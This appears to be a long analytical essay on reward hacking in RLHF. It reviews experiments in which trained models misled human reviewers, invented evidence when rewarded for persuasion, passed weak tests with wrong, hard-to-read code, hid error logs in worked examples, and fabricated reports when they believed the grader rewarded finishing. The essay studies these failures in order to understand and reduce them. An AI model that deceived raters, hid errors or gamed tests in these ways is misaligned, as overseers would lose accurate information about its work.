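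Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. The code cut each passage after 482 tokens, though the average passage has about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is 8.5 times the length the code allowed. They gave the AI model GPT-4o the full passage, the shortened one and the question, and asked whether the shortened passage was enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full passage, GPT-4o picked the right answer 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so its judgements are reasonably trustworthy.

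The reward models received even less information. They were given the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the passage. They could therefore score how plausible an argument sounded, but they couldn't check a quotation or tell whether the answer fit the text. The paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but few readers would have taken the list literally, because it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, and the language model did receive part of it.

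Chandna and colleagues then changed three things:

1. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in about 128,000 tokens.
3. They had the model reason first and answer afterwards, where the original had it answer first and then justify the answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it judged whether the answer was correct and could see which quotations matched the passage word for word.

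With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased, and the model stopped favouring one letter. To find out how much of this was due to the text, the researchers cut the passages again and removed them from the reward model's input, but kept the other changes.

| Run | Model | Passage | Accuracy before and after | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
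| Wen and colleagues, Arena reward | Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens, none for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Repetition with the original code | Llama-2-7B | Same as above | Slight fall | Yes |
| All three changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Full, for both models | 49% → 72% | No |
| Passages cut again | Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened, none for the reward model | Stayed near chance | No |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the model needed access to the passage to become more accurate. This reverses the finding that training on a preference-based reward did not change accuracy, though it isn't surprising, since a model can hardly learn to answer questions about text it never receives.

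The last row casts doubt on a claim in Chandna and colleagues' summary, that the reward hacking came entirely from two information problems, the shortened passages and the reward model's lack of any passage. When they brought both problems back, the hacking didn't return, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. They didn't test these separately because each run with long passages took about three days on eight expensive processors. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a slightly newer model or slightly more realistic instructions.

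That argument relies on a narrow definition of reward hacking, in which the reward must rise while accuracy falls. In the original run, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points and was near chance both before and after. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays near chance is still reward hacking in the usual sense, because the score improves without the work improving. The difference marked by the "no" in the last row may therefore be smaller than it seems, and I would put much more weight on the jump to 72%.

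### What the control run can and can't settle

Wen and colleagues had run a control that seems to count against the missing-text diagnosis. They trained the model again, rewarding an answer if and only if it was correct according to the answer key. Reviewers judged the model's answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the learned rewards. Wen and colleagues took this as a sign that their training code worked and that flaws in the learned rewards had caused the misleading behaviour.

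Correctness could have risen even if the model lacked the text it needed for most questions, because the shortened passage was sufficient for about 13.6% of the validation questions. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 57% of the time (13.6% plus half of 86.4% is 56.8%). It could do somewhat better by using weaker clues, since the opening of a story or the wording of the options may make one answer more likely. A reward based on the answer key would teach the model to use any such clue, while a reward model without the passage would have little basis for doing so. The control is therefore compatible with severe truncation as long as the gain was modest.

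The control, which replaced the learned reward with the answer key, is also compatible with two explanations of the main result. Wen and colleagues suggest that the learned reward taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The other explanation is that the learned reward contained almost no information about correctness, because the reward model never received the passage, so the model could learn only to sound plausible. Using the answer key removes both problems, so the control can't show which one caused the result. A better comparison would have used the same human preferences with a reward model that could read the passage.

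Nothing in the control model's reward depended on the argument, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. Reviewers often voted "unsure", which counted as rejection whether the answer was right or wrong, so the lower false positive rate doesn't mean that the model had become more candid. Being unsure is safer for a reviewer than being misled, but a reviewer who can't recognise correct answers gets little use out of them.

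### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues answered the criticism when it first appeared. They described their work as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study the consequences. They said they had designed the rewards to be flawed but had not designed the deception, since they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that many ordinary rewards can be hacked, and that using one doesn't make the result intentional. They also said intentionality is a matter of degree and accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

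On realism, they said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it, even if the leading ones don't. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who often can't check a long source in the time they have.

The point about truncation is weak. Cutting long inputs may be common, but most developers would want to fix the mistake of removing nine-tenths of the text and then asking about all of it. Input length is also less of a constraint in 2026 than it was for a model limited to 4,096 tokens.

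The point about raters is stronger. People rate summaries of documents they haven't read and answers on subjects they don't know, and a reward model trained on such ratings will learn to favour what sounds right. Separate theoretical work covers raters who see only part of the work. But withholding the passage entirely overstates the problem. The reviewers in this experiment had the passage for three minutes, and about 59% of their verdicts were right before the Arena training, so even hurried access helps somewhat. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier study, who also lacked the full passage, had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

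Given the reply, I think the question-answering experiment is better described as a model organism, which shows that an effect can occur under chosen conditions. I don't think it supports the paper's stronger claim that the effect arises from standard practice, or the impression that training on preferences does nothing for accuracy. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the risk plausible, particularly for future models. They object that we can't use this experiment to estimate how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

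Nobody has challenged the reviewers' verdicts, so the human measurements still stand. Reviewers approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had the source text and a reason to be careful, and did not know which model they were judging. This shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. Training then improves the model's arguments but not its answers, and reviewers with three minutes mostly fail to catch the errors. Some real uses are similar, such as when an AI system answers from incomplete records and the raters have no records.

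The re-run involved no human reviewers, so it showed that a better-informed model gives fewer wrong answers, but not whether people became better or worse at spotting the ones that remained. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model generally has to hack its reward model before it can hack people, so there is little reason to expect it to hack people if it hasn't hacked the reward model. This doesn't follow, because in the four-type example the false positive rate rose even though the reward matched human approval exactly.

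The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time. If reviewers approved 70% of those wrong answers, as they did after the original Arena run, roughly 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved. That is far below the 35% or so implied by the same false positive rate with half the answers wrong, but only slightly below the starting model's figure of about 22%. The starting model was wrong about 48% of the time and had a false positive rate of 46.7%. The repair could therefore make the model much more accurate and still let through nearly as many errors as before any training on approval. If reviewers instead caught most of the remaining errors, the repair would also make the model much safer. Having people judge a few hundred of the repaired model's answers, with three minutes for each, would help considerably in showing which is the case.

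The re-run also covered only one of the original settings. Chandna and colleagues didn't repair the task-specific run, which had produced the worse reviewer errors. Its reward model lacked the passage in the same way, and they saw no reason why that run would be unaffected. They found milder truncation in the programming half but didn't repair and re-run that training either.

### When the reward is persuasion itself

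A newer experiment shows what training does when the model has all the relevant evidence and the reward does not depend on the truth. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade a juror, played by a second AI model. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each case, the trained model acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. The juror model reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

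Training made the models more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction, a model with 4 billion parameters raised that chance by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 37 to 86. The models also invented more evidence, going from about one piece per case before training to more than six after 100 training steps. They invented more in two settings they hadn't trained on as well, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

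These fabrications seem to have become cruder during training. Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training, then asked the models from each stage whether each claim was true according to the evidence. All of the models judged fewer claims from later in training to be true. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human reviewers found the trained model's fabrications more convincing than the starting model's.

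The two results measure different things. In the trial experiment, an AI model checked one isolated claim against the evidence list. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had a few minutes to check a whole argument against a long passage. A claim that is easy to refute against a short list can still get past a person who has no time to check it. The trial experiment involved no people, so it can't show whether human reviewers would have caught more of the later fabrications.

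Both results fit the idea that training makes errors only as subtle as they must be to win the judge's approval. If crude fabrications already persuade the juror, the model gains more from producing more of them than from making each one subtler. In the four-type example, a rater who approves obvious errors will make them more common. A more careful reviewer, or one with better access to the evidence, may then find that errors are more numerous but easier to catch. Rewarding persuasion therefore need not raise the false positive rate, even though Wen and colleagues measured a rise.

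Wei and colleagues also found that the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, and worse still when the researchers asked them in their role as prosecutor. Some of the invented evidence was probably not deliberate deception, because the models no longer identified it as false. This may also partly explain why a probe designed for planted deception failed on Wen and colleagues' model.

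In the re-run, Chandna and colleagues gave the passage to the language model and the reward model at the same time, so their result can't show which of the two needed it more. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models always had the full list of evidence, but they fabricated anyway because the reward didn't depend on staying within it. Training models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed how often they used fabrication and the other tactics the researchers wanted to avoid. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each such tactic cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less. Distortions of the evidence were also harder to remove than coercive language. Giving a model the facts is therefore probably not enough if the person or model scoring its answers can't check them.

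## Code: programs that pass the reviewer's tests and are still wrong

In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues found that training raised the share of wrong programs that reviewers approved by 18 percentage points. Reviewers can run code, which should make them harder to fool than when they judge an argument they have no time to check. But the programs handled the simple inputs that reviewers tried, and their code was hard to read.

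### A reward that imitates a hurried tester

The problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic programming problems. Each has a reference solution and an average of 34 tests, which people wrote without a time limit. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program must give, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, first to imitate reference solutions and then with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

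The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study of how people check programs. People in the study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

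The training therefore used only this imitation of human approval. To show that the imitation was close, Wen and colleagues compared it with their reviewers' verdicts, using a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The reward, which was based on passing two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, and reviewers had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted approval less well than passing the two tests did.

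The reward still differs from a human rater because it depends only on what the program does when it runs. A rater who can't follow a tangled program may mark it down, but this reward didn't penalize tangled code. The experiment can't show whether training on human raters' verdicts would have kept the programs more readable or produced tidy-looking programs that were just as wrong.

### What the reviewers approved

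Wen and colleagues hired 20 reviewers, gave each of them ten practice programs, and dropped those who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. The ten who remained were mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and some had entered programming competitions. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The website blocked copying, so they couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. As in the question-answering half, they didn't know which model had written the program.

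| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. Reviewers wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the reviewers' additional mistakes.

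The arithmetic from the question-answering results also applies here. If correctness had stayed the same, the share of programs that were wrong but approved would have risen by (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, and the share that were correct and approved would not have changed. Nearly all of the additional approvals went to wrong outputs, as in the Arena run.

Estimating roughly how often an approved program was correct also requires the share of all programs that were correct. The researchers who re-ran the question-answering half tested the released starting model for programming and found that about 35% of its programs were correct. At that rate, 65 of every 100 programs would be wrong, and reviewers would approve 29.6% of those 65, or about 19. Since about 31 of every 100 verdicts were mistaken, the other 12 mistakes must have been rejections of correct programs. Applying the changes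 above gives the figures after training.

| Out of 100 programs (estimated) | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 23 | 23 |
| Correct and rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong and approved | 19 | 34 |
| Wrong and rejected | 46 | 31 |

On this estimate, the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 2.2 to about 1.3. Slightly more than half of the approved programs were correct before training, and only about 40% afterwards. The figures are approximate, partly because Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Still, approval was more informative at the start than in question answering, where the ratio was about 1.4. Being able to run the programs probably helped reviewers, but much of that advantage disappeared with training.

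The evidence is statistically weaker than in the question-answering half because there were only ten reviewers. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. If training had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one measured would turn up about 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for each of the question-answering runs.

The payments may also have changed the size of the effect. Reviewers earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, and $2 for an "unsure" verdict. A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. A reviewer who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could therefore expect $5.80 for approving it at full confidence, $3.20 at 75% confidence, and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" verdicts and warn against reading the confidence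 levels as probabilities.

The payments probably produced more approvals than ordinary review would, because a programmer at work can send a doubtful program back. The payments were the same for both models, but they may have had more effect on reviews of the trained model if its programs more often passed the reviewers' tests while leaving them with little understanding of the code. Even so, reviewers gave most of the additional wrong approvals at 75% confidence, although full confidence paid better on average. They seem to have kept some doubt, and a second check on hesitant approvals might have caught some of the errors.

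### How a worse program got past the reviewer

In one of the paper's examples, both models wrote an incorrect program for the same problem. Reviewers rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

The starting model's program put its main decision in a helper function named "check", a short, separate piece of code that a reader can examine on its own. Reviewers found the fault by reading it. The trained model's program had no helper functions. It used nested loops and if-statements, so reviewers had to keep track of many conditions at once to follow any one line. They turned to testing, and the program passed every test they wrote.

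That would be very unlikely if their tests had resembled the full set. In the cases Wen and colleagues describe, reviewers generally wrote three to five tests. A program that passes 26.8% of the full set would pass three tests drawn at random about 2% of the time, and five about 0.1% of the time. The reviewers' tests must have been much easier than average for this program, and it would probably have passed a few more of the same kind.

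Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for working on simple inputs, and reviewers tried simple inputs. The model needn't have learned anything about reviewers. If this is right, reviewers could recover much of their accuracy by testing large numbers, empty lists and other awkward cases.

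As in question answering, training also removed a sign of carelessness that reviewers relied on. Reviewers often began by looking for lines likely to fail in extreme cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In the cinema-queue problem, the starting model's program read the notes held by the previous two people without checking that there were two people ahead, and reviewers noticed. The trained model's program included that check but was wrong for other reasons.

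The measurements show the same pattern. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than the starting model's. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program, and it rises with each added branch.

The researchers didn't test whether complexity caused the additional approvals, since the trained model's programs differed in other ways too. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the change as human-written or AI-written made no statistically detectable difference. Because Singh and colleagues varied the complexity themselves, the result supports the idea that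 complex code weakens review.

### Length limits and thin tests

The flaw that undermined the question-answering result also affected the programming half, though less severely. The researchers who re-ran the question-answering half found that the training code cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, which shortened about a third of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, although some reference solutions are longer.

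Either limit could make programs harder to read for reasons unrelated to human checking. A program that exceeds the length limit is cut off and will usually fail its tests, so training may favour dense code over helper functions, which take up space. A model that sees only part of the description may also add branches to cover cases it can't read about. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not repeat the training without them to check.

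There are good reasons to share their doubt. Most of the descriptions were complete, so the model usually had the information it needed. The reward also came from running the program, so it always depended partly on whether the program worked. The question-answering reward model, by contrast, never received the passage.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues provides stronger evidence. In the programming version, a program earned the reward only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than when the reward was based on two tests. Reviewers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

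The control probably used the same length limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain the difference between the two runs, because dense code that avoids being cut off is as useful for passing all the tests as for passing two. In question answering, the control also removed a reward model that had no access to the passage, whereas here the main change was the number of tests. The limits might still do more harm when combined with a small set of tests than they do alone, and re-running the experiment with longer limits would settle that.

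The result is therefore best seen as evidence about training on too few tests. This makes it less direct evidence about human approval but more relevant to current practice, since developers now train coding models largely on automatic tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that incorrect code that passes its tests is still common in training data. The researchers ran 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the proposed change passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the task description covered.

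Tests added to close these gaps may also be wrong. When the same researchers had language models write such tests, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the real fix. Training on those would penalise correct programs. The audit had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the faulty changes a person would have caught.

### How well people catch faults in AI-written code

Newer experiments measure how often people miss faults, but not whether training made the faults harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that edits the code itself when asked. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the agent's code that the automatic checks supplied with the task didn't reveal. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.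 Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they submitted the code when they were satisfied.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with usable results. Nearly all of them checked more than the task required, but much of that checking could not have revealed the fault.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
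| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all of these stages. The largest drop-off came early, when people reran the supplied example or simply asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A few participants produced evidence that revealed a fault but misread it.

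Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was above 4 for both the refund error, which participants fixed in 9 of 12 attempts, and a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, which they fixed in only 1 of 12. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore do little to identify the programs that need another look.

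Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used coding agents did no better than those who rarely used them. The overall share of faults fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They checked no more often, but they recognised the fault more often when they did check. Such feedback is probably rare in ordinary work, because a fault that gets past the reviewer may take months to cause a noticeable problem.

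The researchers planted these faults themselves, so the experiment measures a weakness that training on approval could exploit, not a result of such training. Participants readily noticed faults that made the supplied checks fail, so a shift from visible to hidden faults would raise their false positive rate. They missed 55% of the hidden faults, excluding the four tasks in which they saw the fault but failed to repair it. Assuming they caught every visible fault, their false positive rate would be about 18% if a third of all faults were hidden and about 49% if nine-tenths were.

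The shift could also make reviewers less alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds up, making obvious errors rarer would change the mix of errors and also give reviewers fewer reminders to look closely. The four-type example leaves out this second effect because it holds constant a reviewer's chance of catching each kind of error.

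To give reviewers less to read, some researchers have proposed having them check assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a short line of code stating what must be true of a program's output. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can judge assertions reliably. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 26 small functions, with each programmer judging ten assertions. The mistakes were the models' own, although the researchers had removed trivial and badly formed assertions.

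Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, with about the same confidence in both cases. If every incorrect assertion they missed counts as approved, the false positive rate is 51% and an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, an approval would raise the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to only 59%.

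One function in the experiment returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable, but it kept repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned a single 1, while the assertion required two. Ten programmers who talked through similar judgements often compared an assertion with the function's description piece by piece. This may explain why they missed faults of this kind, since an assertion can address everything in the description and still be wrong for certain inputs.

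Kaufman and colleagues also varied the plain-language comments that accompanied the assertions. Comments gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, but they raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25. This is a problem for any training that rewards explanations people like, because an explanation can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

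These rates depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how often people approve faulty code at work. Neither experiment compares a model before and after training. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment does, but it used a small model that is several generations old. Repeating it with a current coding model and professional reviewers would be far more useful than measuring again how often people miss planted faults.

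Professional developers report being stricter with code written by AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). If some uncertainty remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for one written by a person. For AI-written changes, they were also less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more inclined to reason through critical cases themselves. This is a sensible response to programs that do well on simple tests and fail elsewhere.

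However, the survey records what developers say they do, and Rahman and colleagues had no faulty programs to check those answers against. They also cite studies of software projects in which many changes proposed by AI agents received no human review.

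## Raters who cannot see the whole work or its results

Many raters have less information than a programmer who can run the code under review. Some see only a log or summary of what an AI system did, and others rate advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. Even a careful expert can then approve a wrong output, because the facts needed to judge it are missing.

An early case appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 account of training game-playing systems and simulated robots on human feedback. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) retells the case with a ball. The rater believes the hand has grasped the ball and gives positive feedback. A single camera shows depth poorly, and a second one at another angle would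 probably have shown that the hand was not holding the object.

Language models now do much of their work unseen by raters, if only because there is too much to read. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts by observing that people may lack the time and capacity to assess everything an AI agent did, so they judge the agent on only part of its work.

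### What a rater infers from a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. The AI system has full information about its surroundings, but the rater sees only some observations, such as a log file, and uses them to estimate what may have happened. The work's apparent value is the average value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Its true value is the value of what really happened. Raters choose between two pieces of work by apparent value, with the same kind of random error as in the reward model's formula. Standard RLHF treats raters as if they saw everything, so the reward model learns apparent value.

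The rater overestimates the work when its apparent value is higher than its true value, and underestimates it when the reverse holds. Averaged over everything a system does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways training can go wrong. Both definitions compare the trained system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a better policy it could have followed.

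- In **deceptive inflation**, the policy has a higher apparent value and raters overestimate it more.
- In **overjustification**, the policy has a lower true value and raters underestimate it less. The system pays a real cost to make a good impression.

Overjustification is a failure even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

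### Hidden error messages, with numbers

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a working CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed attempt loses 5. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 6 points because people dislike concealment. Attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time.

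The rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried or failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely.

| What happened after the drivers | CUDA entry in the log | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Attempt failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
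| No attempt | None | 1 | −2 |

An assistant that logs everything averages 3.5 points, halfway between 11 and −4, and appears to the rater to do so. An assistant that hides errors averages 3 but appears to average 4.5. Training on the rater's choices therefore favours hiding errors, which is a form of deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues trained a small system on the choices of a simulated rater with these beliefs, it learned to hide errors.

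A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide failures. If the rater is 5/6 sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, they would score silence at 1 − (5/6 × 6), or −4, the same as an admitted failure. Above that level of suspicion, admitting the failure scores higher. If people mind concealment more, so that the extra penalty for it is 5 points instead of 1, the threshold falls to 50%.

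Suspicion causes a different problem when stopping is the right decision. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 point, while an openly logged attempt averages −2.5. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals an error values that log at −4.4. The attempt now looks better than stopping, so training selects it and gives up 3.5 points of true value to show that nothing is hidden, which is called overjustification. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best here, because an attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and a better one when it succeeds.

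The gap between apparent and true value would disappear on average if raters knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from it. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so raters would have to keep revising how they interpret a silent log, and they would probably lag behind.

### Why one of the two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, a policy trained on partial views must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. First, each situation must always produce the same observation, so that the reward model learns apparent value exactly. Second, raters must supply unlimited comparisons, and training must find a policy with the highest possible apparent value. Third, the trained policy must not be truly the best, and the truly best policy must not also have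 the highest apparent value.

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so by the equation above, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Raters must either overestimate it more, which combined with its higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which combined with its lower true value is overjustification.

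Because the result follows so directly from the definitions, it does not show how much value training would lose in practice. The loss could be tiny, and real training stops well short of the highest possible score. As with other reward hacking, neither failure requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues add that the same problem affects methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

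Later in training, a model's behaviour may also depend on what it has learned about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning process. Each version was given contrasting beliefs, either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The early version behaved much the same under both. The late version was far more willing to fabricate a report and break an explicit promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. The experiment varied the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded, not what the grader could see, so it doesn't test Lang and colleagues' account. It does suggest that a model's own reports are a poor substitute for seeing the work.

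### When modelling the rater's view helps

Developers could try to correct for raters' limited view if they knew what raters saw and what they inferred from it. Another example from Lang and colleagues shows how. An assistant has installed Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Attempts succeed half the time. By default, a failed attempt leaves an error in the log and a successful one leaves nothing, but the assistant can ask for a detailed log. Compared with stopping, a failure is worth −1 point and a success is worth 5. A success with a detailed log is worth only 4 because the rater doesn't want to read the log.

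When the log contains nothing about NumPy, the rater trusts to some degree that the assistant installed it quietly. The apparent values below follow from the paper's formulas.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
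| Don't install NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The assistant should ideally complete the installation without producing logs. Ordinary RLHF instead teaches it to skip the installation if the rater is trusting, and to produce logs that nobody wants if the rater is distrustful.

Now suppose that the learning system is given the rater's level of trust, 90%. A silent log is rated at 4.5 points. The system can work out the value of stopping after Python separately, because every other course of events leaves a distinct log, including a failed NumPy attempt with Python and one without it. If stopping is worth 0, then 4.5 = 0.9 × (value of a quiet success), so a quiet success is worth 5. Training with these corrected values leads to the right policy. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, this correction worked at both levels of trust.

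The correction fails when two outcomes look the same to the rater. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. The ratings therefore depend only on the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the ratings, but so does a value of 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors hidden. A system that learned the second pair of values would hide errors, and further ratings would never correct it.

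In general, let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each possible log and a column for each course of events, and let G be the list of true values. Ratings depend only on the product B × G, so the learning system cannot detect a change D in the values if B × D = 0. In the CUDA example, D is −10 for one kind of success and +10 for the other, and these cancel because the rater considers the two equally likely. Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes the ambiguity, counting only those that some assignment of rewards to individual situations could produce. If there are none, ratings determine the true values up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Otherwise, the learning system can find the true values only with information from another source or by a lucky guess.

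In experiments by Lang and colleagues, the corrected training still produced a policy of hiding errors when CUDA succeeded half the time. When CUDA succeeded 10% of the time, the training produced the correct policy, which was to stop, but the ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the result to luck.

These were tiny simulated worlds with a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers had specified. Real raters differ from one another, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops the idea of modelling raters' beliefs but concedes that precise models are unrealistic, since researchers lack even a list of the features that people attend to. Showing raters more of the work seems more promising. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few laborious full inspections with many easier partial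 ones, or letting raters question the system about what it did. Questioning depends on the system answering truthfully, and getting it to do so is an unsolved problem.

### Advice rated on the spot

A rater who reads a whole conversation may still not know whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each customer chooses among three products, has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and prefers a low price. The chatbot has a list of eight features for each product, some marked "not specified", and the customer has to ask about these features.

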